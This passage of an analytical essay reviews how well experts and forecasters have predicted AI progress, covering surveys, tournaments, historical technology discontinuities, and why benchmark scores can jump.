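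The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. So more than half expected them by 2022, and most of those people were too optimistic, unless one sets the bar for human intelligence quite low. But 42% is a large minority, and the field was never as united in its optimism as one would think from the famous quotations.

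After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser thinks this was partly because they had learned from their earlier mistakes. That lesson may also have made them too cautious about Go, although none of the forecasters in the table gave this as a reason.

### The 2016 survey

A much better test began seven weeks after the Lee Sedol match. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace, John Salvatier and three colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 replies and published the main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Those who replied were a little more junior than those who didn't, but seniority made no clear difference to their forecasts.

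The team worded each question about dates in two ways and showed each person only one. With *fixed probabilities*, respondents gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. With *fixed years*, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, the answers are three points on the same curve, which gives the probability that the event has happened by a given time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

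AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked about human-level AI in the form of *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked about *full automation of labour*, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's page lists the median answers.

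| Event | Years until 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driving automated | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% |
| Retail sales automated | 5, 13.5, 20 | 30%, 60%, 91.5% |
| AI research automated | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% |
| HLMI | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (within 40 years) |
| Full automation of labour | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% |

These answers are inconsistent in two ways. People who named a year gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while people who named a probability gave it only 30% over the same period. That difference is fairly small, but the one between HLMI and full automation is much larger. A machine that does every task better than people can also do every job, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the averaged curves reach 50% after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for full automation. Among people who named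 a probability, the median chance within 20 years was a thousand times higher for HLMI than for full automation.

One likely reason is that the researchers answered the automation question last in a series about particular jobs. They had just thought about truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. It's easy to give a round number of years for something as abstract as "every task", but people seem to see more obstacles once they have a specific difficult job in mind.

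Respondents also disagreed with each other. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years on average, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Many seem not to have known this, since more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date.

The team also asked what would happen after HLMI. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically (for example, tenfold) within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The chances of machines becoming vastly better than humans at all professions over the same periods were put at 10% and 50%. Most of these researchers therefore thought an abrupt takeoff was possible but unlikely. A change of wording moved their date for HLMI by decades, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages.

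### Scoring the milestones

HLMI forecasts can't be scored for a long time, but the team also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a history essay for school and winning at the video game Angry Birds. Each respondent forecast four, chosen at random. Taken together, they expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 within ten years.

One milestone required a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, which is about 50,000 for Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero needed millions, so it didn't meet this standard. The median respondent gave the milestone an even chance of being met by about the end of 2024.

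Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. He used only the fixed-probability answers, because the other version asked about fixed dates, and the earliest was still in the future. The survey defined a milestone as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore looked at which milestones the experts had expected to be feasible within five and a half years, and gave laboratories one more year to reach them publicly. He judged that laboratories had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9.

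He then gave the median forecasts a Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability of an event and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Levermore had only three points on each curve, so he rounded the probability down to the nearest of them (or up to 10% if even that was too high). His table of milestones is enough to work out where the score comes from.

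| Probability he used | Milestones | Reached | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Over 70% of the error comes from the six milestones in the first row that AI reached early, and his rounding makes the forecasts for these look worse than they were. For example, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of writing simple Python code within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10 years. A straight line between those points gives 24% at 5.5 years, but he scored the experts as if they had said 10%.

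Levermore concludes that the experts did fairly well, but a person who said 30% for every milestone would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts. The experts were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach, but on this scoring they showed little skill at predicting which ones. They did have some skill, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, although he tried only one shuffle.

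He also tested whether the experts would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress. The score would have been 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if all had been 1.5 times closer. This suggests the experts had the overall pace about right. But four of the seven dates in the 50% row were exactly five years, just inside his cutoff, so a small shift changes how he scores them.

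Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the same survey by comparing the date of each milestone with the date by which the experts gave it an even chance. He counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue, and saw no bias in either direction. (His table has six late ones if a miss of one year counts as on time.) He was impressed that the experts had correctly picked 2023 for a high school history essay.

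That balance was provisional, because 21 of the 32 milestones had forecast dates after 2023 and could only be counted as early or undecided at that point. All six early milestones came from this group. Some of the other 15 were bound to turn out late, so a tally made in 2023 couldn't rule out a bias towards optimism among the experts.

### How much the scorers had to decide

Levermore and Alexander agree that AI had reached ten of the milestones, and Alexander also counts the history essay. But many of the decisions were close. Levermore changed his mind about two milestones, StarCraft and explaining moves in a game, and this alone raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Alexander lists transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as done in one of his tables but not in another.

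The exact wording of a milestone also affects whether it counts as met. AI Impacts gives the original wording of the Atari milestone as outperforming professional game testers on all Atari games, with no knowledge specific to any one game. Alexander describes it as beating the best human players, and neither scorer thought AI had mastered Atari games. In 2020, Agent57 beat the standard human score, which comes from a professional tester, on all 57 games of the usual set. It arguably met the original milestone six years before the experts' date, although there are more than 57 Atari games.

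In 2019, AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of ranked StarCraft players. But the forecast milestone required beating the best humans at least half the time, using only video of the screen, so someone scoring forecasts from headlines might have wrongly counted it as met.

The definition of "feasible" also makes experts look more optimistic than they were. They forecast what the best-resourced laboratories could do if they tried, but scorers can only see what somebody has done. Alexander found the experts clearly overconfident only about Angry Birds, where they had been 90% sure that AI would win by 2022. No leading laboratory is known to have made a serious attempt at the game, so the missed forecast may reflect researchers' lack of interest more than the limits of AI.

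### Asking again in 2019 and 2022

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 follow-up survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences. They gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, close to the 2016 result. Among those who had also taken part in 2016, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but this group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The new respondents expected several near-term milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016.

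Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022, with the same questions and about 740 respondents, 45 of whom had answered the first survey. Alexander describes the results as much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than the median expert predicted, and none came on time or late. The experts had thought there was less than a 10% chance of eight of them happening so soon.

AI had already reached three of the nine milestones, so the experts' answers for those weren't really forecasts. Grace kept them in the list so that the two surveys would match. For example, Pluribus had beaten professionals at poker in 2019, but the experts expected AI to reach World Series of Poker level in 2027. They might have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, and so read the question as asking about something harder.

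That can't explain the rest. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and the judges decided it had reached five new milestones. The median forecasts for these were four, five, five, nine and ten years. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year, so all five were already feasible when the experts answered.

Alexander thinks the experts may not have been making detailed forecasts in either survey. Someone who wants to say that a problem is hard but solvable picks a number of years that sounds right, and the same number sounds right in 2016 and in 2022. The median shift between the surveys was three years. All the dates would have moved six years later if the experts had only picked numbers this way, and none would have moved if they had kept to their earlier forecasts.

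The habit was harmless in 2016, when tasks of medium difficulty really were about six years away, but by 2022 they were months away. If this explanation is right, the first survey was accurate partly by luck. The explanation is uncertain because the surveys had mostly different respondents, but it fits how answers changed with the wording.

The experts did move a few of their forecasts much closer to the present. They now expected AI to prove publishable mathematical theorems by 2037 instead of 2066, and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students, by 2027 instead of 2051.

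### Tournaments and bets

Professional forecasters, who might be expected to do better than busy researchers, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which they predicted the best scores on several AI benchmarks for the following years. One benchmark was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected that to rise to nearly 13% by June 2022, but it rose to 50%.

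They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, though by less. They expected 57%, and the best system scored 67.5%. But they overestimated how well image classifiers would resist pictures altered to fool them. The two largest surprises were in language models.

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 discussion looking for something they would predict differently. They settled on a bet about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Brundage had called for more forecasts with stated probabilities, and this was one of the clearest.

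In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky won, but the result should only modestly change opinions about his wider disagreement with Christiano. Both had thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the odds in favour of his view. Someone who had thought their views equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky's a two-thirds chance.

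Forecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute were further off. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Across four questions, about the Olympiad, MATH, MMLU and a reading test, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of under 10%, and the experts about 25%. Skill at forecasting politics and economics didn't carry over to AI. Knowing the field helped, but the experts still underestimated progress.

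Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to people with good records, offers a larger sample. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts were better than a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, but the improvement was smaller on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points). Alexander calls it about half as big, but it is 70% as big. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site may ask harder questions about it.

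Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described very fast progress towards superhuman AI. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had been slower than they had forecast. They had expected faster progress than most experts did, and actual progress fell somewhere between their forecasts and those from the tournament.

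In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected general AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI would have to be better than the top tenth of professionals at nearly every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about 2050 if high scores don't translate into the ability to do whole jobs.

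### Which way the errors ran

These results are fairly strong evidence that experts underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks, at least for language and mathematics since 2021. It is much less certain that they overestimate its practical effects.

Among the 2016 milestones, transcribing speech and writing simple programs came earlier than experts forecast, while folding laundry and answering calls for a bank came later. Several games also came late, though they are much more like benchmarks than jobs. According to Levermore, AI improved faster than the experts forecast at writing and coding, and more slowly at games and robotics. That division fits the record better than one between tests and practical uses.

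Few of the scored forecasts concern practical effects. Grace and her colleagues told respondents to think about what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The respondents gave truck driving an even chance of being automatable by 2026, and that date has now arrived. Driverless trucks carry freight on a few American routes, but people still drive nearly all other trucks. This doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because the question was whether machines *could* be built to do the job better and more cheaply. Forecasts of how many drivers would lose their jobs would have been a better test of how well experts predict practical effects.

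Many of these forecasts also depended on an unstated assumption about how much money and computing power people would use. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) gives an unusually clear example. Brundage had predicted, with 80% confidence, that the best median score on Atari games would be between 300% and 500% of the human level by the end of 2017. The Ape-X system reached 434%, so he was right, but it used far more computing power than earlier programs. The best result he knew of with resources comparable to theirs was 223%, which would have made his forecast wrong.

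His 2017 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance. He did best on subjects he knew well and when he could extend a numerical trend. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on a feeling that an area was "hot". One miss was his forecast of a 70% chance that AI would reach superhuman play at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Extrapolating from past trends only partly corrects forecasting errors. On the MATH benchmark, forecasters had very few past results to extrapolate from, and the systems that raised the score to 50% combined larger models, training on mathematical text, and better methods for working through problems. A forecast that states its assumptions about such inputs is more useful when it fails, because readers can then see whether methods improved faster than expected or developers spent more.

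## How often other technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

AlphaGo Zero was probably several years ahead of the trend in Go programs, and perhaps more than ten. Whether that makes AI unusual depends on how often other technologies have made similar jumps. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives, telegraphs and much else.

### How the researchers looked for jumps

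AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. Some came from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, some from a bounty the group had offered, and some from searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. For each technology they investigated, they looked for measures with usable historical data. A new cotton gin, for instance, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what the cleaning costs or how many workers get hurt, and each of these is a separate trend. They skipped measures nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, which could jump for no interesting reason, according to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

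Estimating the past rate of progress took judgement. The researchers assumed that a trend was linear (the same amount of progress each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless it was very clearly something else. They then took the average rate over whichever earlier period seemed relevant. They didn't change the rate they expected after one unusually fast advance, but they started a new, faster trend after two in a row.

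A moderate jump puts a technology 10 to 100 years ahead of its trend, a large jump puts it further ahead, and a robust jump departs from a clear earlier trend. Most jumps weren't robust, because the earlier data points were too few or too scattered to support a confident forecast.

### What they found

The group completed 21 case studies, which covered 38 trends.

| | All jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years | Robust jumps | Robust jumps over 100 years |
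|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Only ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last column, because some events caused jumps in several trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each event.

| Date | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
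| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German cannon | altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest span | over 100 |
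| 1945 | nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | intercontinental missile | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | a ceramic superconductor | highest working temperature | 140 |

Robust large jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points, but on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Most progress therefore did not come from these jumps, even in a collection of technologies known for sudden advances.

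Four of the ten events concern crossing the Atlantic, and Grace's account of the 1919 flight suggests why. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the record for ocean liners reached that speed in 1909. If the plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But no plane had the range until 1919, and by then planes were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Gradual progress in range and speed produced a sudden jump in the time it took to cross an ocean. Someone who had followed planes as well as ships could have predicted it.

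### Nuclear weapons

In the thousand years before 1945, the best explosives improved from about half the energy of TNT per unit of weight to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the energy of TNT, another eleven doublings in a field where one had taken centuries. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or over 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

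The cost of explosive power tells a different story. The next table gives AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, US plan of 2013 | $400 |

By these figures, nuclear weapons were at first no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy, and only later became much cheaper. The evidence is weak. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb, so conventional weapons cost more than the table shows. Still, even if the early cost figures were off by several times, they would not show a jump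 like the one in energy per weight.

The United States spent roughly 1% of a year's national output on nuclear weapons, according to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, within a few years of physicists coming to think them plausible. The money explains why the bomb arrived so soon, but the size of the jump came mostly from physics, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. (When people compare AI to nuclear weapons, they usually have the chain reaction in mind and not this jump, as Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out.)

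AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The full set of trends fits this idea. Sixteen of them track features that are useful but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six that came closest to measuring how well a product does its job had two jumps in total, neither large.

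Go programs are built to play well, so this pattern suggests that their playing strength should improve fairly smoothly. But the explanation depends on how hard people have searched for improvements, and few people had worked seriously on Go before 2014, so it applies less well to Go than to chess.

### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Physicists found the first one in 1911, and over the next 75 years they raised the record from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to a little under 30. The accepted theory seemed to rule out going much higher. In 1986, a new kind of ceramic worked at 35 kelvin, and a year later a related material worked at 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) gives the earlier rate of progress as 0.41 kelvin a year, so the size of the 1987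 jump was

(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

Unlike the jump made by the Eiffel Tower, this one began a period of faster progress. AI Impacts finds an average gain of 5.7 kelvin a year from 1986 onwards, including the jump itself. If the data run to 2015, the average without the jump is still almost 4 kelvin a year, about nine times the old rate.

Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because when progress speeds up, the first record at the new pace can look like a jump from the old trend. At 5.7 kelvin a year, one year's gain would equal nearly 14 years of progress at the old rate. If the pattern is real, though, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

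### Image recognition

Every entrant in the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests mislabelled at least 25% of the pictures, and in 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet was 3 years ahead of the trend, well short of a moderate jump.

Going from 50% error to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%, but both count as the same amount of progress in that figure. The group therefore also tried two other scales. AlexNet was 4 years ahead of the trend on the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years ahead on its reciprocal (1 divided by the error rate).

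The larger problem is that the estimate of past progress rests on one year's change, from the 2010 contest to the 2011 one. If progress that year was twice the normal rate, AlexNet made 14 years' worth of progress on the reciprocal scale instead of 7, and was 13 years ahead of the trend. If it was half the normal rate, AlexNet was 2.5 years ahead. Chess has decades of ratings and no jump of more than four years, so it is much better evidence that AI progress can be smooth.

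### How the shape of the trend changes the answer

The jumps found in a technology's record depend heavily on the curve its trend is expected to follow, as ship size shows. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) covers the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. If the trend is treated as a straight line until 1804 and an exponential curve after that, the record contains eleven jumps of ten years or more. The largest is 77 years, for HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two warships with an armoured iron hull.

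But ship size also fits a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps speeding up until it reaches infinity at a definite date:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3),

where c and d are constants fitted to the data. On this curve all eleven jumps disappear, and *Warrior* is only nine years early. The result is partly built in, because the curve reaches infinity in about 1869. No ship can be further ahead of its time than the number of years left until then, however big it is.

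The same choice of trend curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about six times larger by volume than any other afloat. Its cargo capacity was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, the largest lead possible against that curve in 1858. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere compared the ship's length with that of other ships and found it about 40 years early.

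The hyperbola fits the past better, but it predicted ships of unlimited size within a few years, so the exponential trend is the more sensible forecast even though it makes history look jumpier. A jump also needn't reflect a technical breakthrough. The *Great Eastern* was innovative, but it lost money, and shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed its size. Such a large ship may not have been built earlier partly because nobody needed one.

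Poor data can create apparent jumps too. The study's figures for book production come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a point a century off the trend is not surprising. Two little-known cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 appear to be over a thousand years ahead of trend, probably because records of earlier machines are missing. Eli Whitney's gin of 1793 was only 10 to 25 years ahead.

### A less selective sample

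AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its frequencies are too high for technology in general. It found robust large jumps in 32% of its trends, which it calls a loose upper bound. The share in its own trends could be higher than 32%, because it examined some of them over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors weren't looking for jumps, to try to avoid the selection problem. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the list. He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for a robust large jump, which would be 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%.

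Sempere made these judgements quickly, with few measurements, and a comparison in the comments suggests he counted too many big jumps. AI Impacts had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought seven had plausibly made a big jump, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three, all of them large and robust. If only three sevenths of his 12 big jumps were real, about 5 of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have made one. That is close to his own estimate and well below 32%, although it rests on very few cases.

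### Citations as a test of lumpiness

Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI progress comes in unusually large jumps. The economist Robin Hanson proposed testing this claim with citation counts. He argued that bigger advances attract more citations, so if Yudkowsky was right, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of them. Studies of innovation usually find that most of the value comes from many small advances, and Hanson expected the same of AI.

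The test is possible because citations follow a similar pattern in most fields. An article in *Science* that Hanson quotes divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After that adjustment, most fields fall on nearly the same curve, so a paper with ten times the average is about as rare in one field as in another. Machine learning would stand out if it had a larger share of very highly cited papers, but Hanson predicted that it wouldn't differ much from other fields.

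Hanson later added an objection to his own test. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the three best advances in one field are worth 100, 10 and 1, and in another 12, 10 and 8. If researchers in both fields give the best paper 500 citations, the next 50 and the third 5, the citations look identical although the first field is far lumpier. Hanson thought such a match would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness, but that is the question the test was meant to answer.

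Another problem is that papers with many citations tend to attract more, according to the *Science* article. This could leave every field with a few papers that have far more citations than the rest, even if the underlying advances were similar in size. Hanson also suggested comparing the value of patents across fields, which would be better because money measures size more directly.

Even a good test of this kind could miss some jumps, because a series of small research steps can produce a sudden result. One of Hanson's readers noted that the first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which added any explosive power until they were combined. The power then went from zero to 22 kilotons.

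### Applying the base rate to AI

AlphaGo's jump is not extraordinary by the standards of this study. Even at 14 years ahead of the trend, the top of the range given earlier, it would be near the bottom of the study's list, in which 39 of 88 jumps were of more than 100 years. It also might not count as robust, because the Go record is patchy.

AI Impacts found about one robust large jump per thousand years of data in an average trend. At that rate, a single measure has about a 1% chance of such a jump in ten years. Someone following a hundred unrelated measures would expect to see one over that time, so an isolated jump somewhere in AI would be weak evidence that the field is special. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly argues that if AlphaZero's ability to play several games was a jump, that wouldn't imply jumps in other parts of AI,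 though it would matter more if people had already been working hard on that measure. The same page calls the base rate of large jumps "extremely low", but it was written before the study was finished. Grace later wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find in a field that moves quickly, where a leap big enough to change the world could fail to count as even a moderate discontinuity. A commenter on Sempere's post imagined a secret American AI project that cost a trillion dollars, about 10,000 times as much as the largest projects of the time. Computing power was growing so fast that the project would have been slightly less than 4 years ahead of the trend. At the more recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase equals less than 6 years of growth, and a ten-year jump would require a nearly ten-million-fold increase.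 The problem isn't limited to AI, since Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), who estimated rates of improvement from patents, found that the fastest-improving technologies are mostly software.

The study also leaves out the first appearance of something new, when a measure goes from zero to a positive number. AI Impacts argues that this rarely matters, because an important invention should also cause a jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Another commenter on Sempere's post doubted that such trends help much in practice. He wrote that shipbuilding may have progressed smoothly in European records but would not have seemed smooth to the Aztecs.

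Sempere put the chance of a robust large jump in AI at about 30%, three or four times his figure for technology in general. He based the higher figure on his experience as a forecaster, and perhaps on GPT-3, which he thought might have been a jump for language models. Critics replied that GPT-3 had continued an existing trend with a larger investment. Sempere also noted that his estimates might hold only while humans do the research, as they did for every technology on his list.

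## Why benchmark scores can rise suddenly

Scores on AI benchmarks can jump even when the systems improve gradually. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and many of these rules give no credit for a task that a system almost completes.

### Fifty correct steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, completes the task with probability

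p⁵⁰.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be correct, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.5% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99% raises its success rate to about 60%, so cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten increases the score more than a hundredfold.

The next table follows a system that halves its error rate every year. All these numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

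| Year | Chance of a mistake at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.625% | 94% | 73% |

The system improves at the same rate throughout, yet its score on the 50-step task stays near zero for two years and then climbs by 20 to 25 points a year. Someone who tested the system only in years 1 and 4 would see a rise from 0.5% to 53% and might think something new had happened in between. The steepest climb on the 10-step task comes about two years earlier, so when the jump comes depends on the task's length as well as on the system.

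Real systems can also notice and fix some of their mistakes. If a system with 90% reliability fixed nine out of ten of its errors in time, its effective reliability would be 99%, and its score would rise from 0.5% to 60% even though it made as many errors as before. Software that helps a system keep track of its work can therefore raise a score as much as a far better model would.

Measuring each step would make the final score easier to forecast, though still not easy. A forecaster who knew that next year's system would get either 98% or 99% of steps right could only narrow the final score to either 36% or 61%.

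### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden rises in language models' scores have this kind of explanation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks among the examples. Small models do no better than random guessing on these, while models above a certain size do much better.

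In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of measure might cause the jumps. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains their argument with a score of the form xⁿ, as in the 50-step example. If researchers test only a few model sizes, such a curve looks like a leap. Many benchmarks count an answer as correct only if every character matches. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time scores 3% on such a test, and one that gets each digit right 95% of the time scores 77%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the probability that models give to each piece of the correct answer rises smoothly with size, even where the score jumps.

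*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) objects that a smooth measure can miss the ability being tested. On a multiple-choice test, a model has to tell right options from wrong ones. The probability it gives to the right option can rise without the model getting better at this, if the probability of the wrong options rises too.

They made a similar objection to the Brier score, which for multiple choice adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first one averages 1.5, and a model that always puts 25% on each gets 0.75. The second model looks twice as good, but neither has learned anything about the questions. A smooth curve doesn't prove that an ability grew smoothly, because early gains may come from something else, such as learning not to be overconfident.

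Du and colleagues compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models performed at chance until the loss fell to a certain level and then began to improve. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that this tipping point remains even on continuous measures. Du and colleagues proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss don't. By that definition, a small model with enough training could show the same abilities as a larger one.

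Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 for a third explanation, that supposedly new abilities come from combining things models already do, mainly learning from examples in the prompt, remembering their training data and knowing the language. Even if that is right, the score can still rise abruptly when the combination starts to work.

The dispute isn't settled. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still describes some improvements as abrupt and hard to foresee. The reply by Schaeffer and his co-authors establishes that a jump in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but it gives less support to the idea that people could have predicted the jump. A forecaster would have had to choose the right smooth measure beforehand and know how it translates into accuracy, and researchers usually work that out after a model has succeeded.

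### When the jump matters anyway

A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still be real for the people who use a system. When each step is 90% reliable, a person supervising the 50-step task has to correct about five mistakes each time. At 99%, they correct about one mistake every two tasks, and their work falls steadily as the system improves between those levels. Without a supervisor, the system goes from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

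The change is larger still if the finished work is easy to check, because a user can then run the system five times and keep a result that works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 2.5% at 90% reliability and 99% at 99% reliability.

For the same reason, a score near zero is poor evidence that an ability is far away. In the table above, the system goes from 0.5% to over 50% in three years without improving any faster than before, so observers who see only the final score get very little warning.

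### ARC-AGI-3

One of the steepest recent rises was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking video games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time, with no instructions or stated goal. The games contain no words or numbers, so players have to work out the rules by experimenting.

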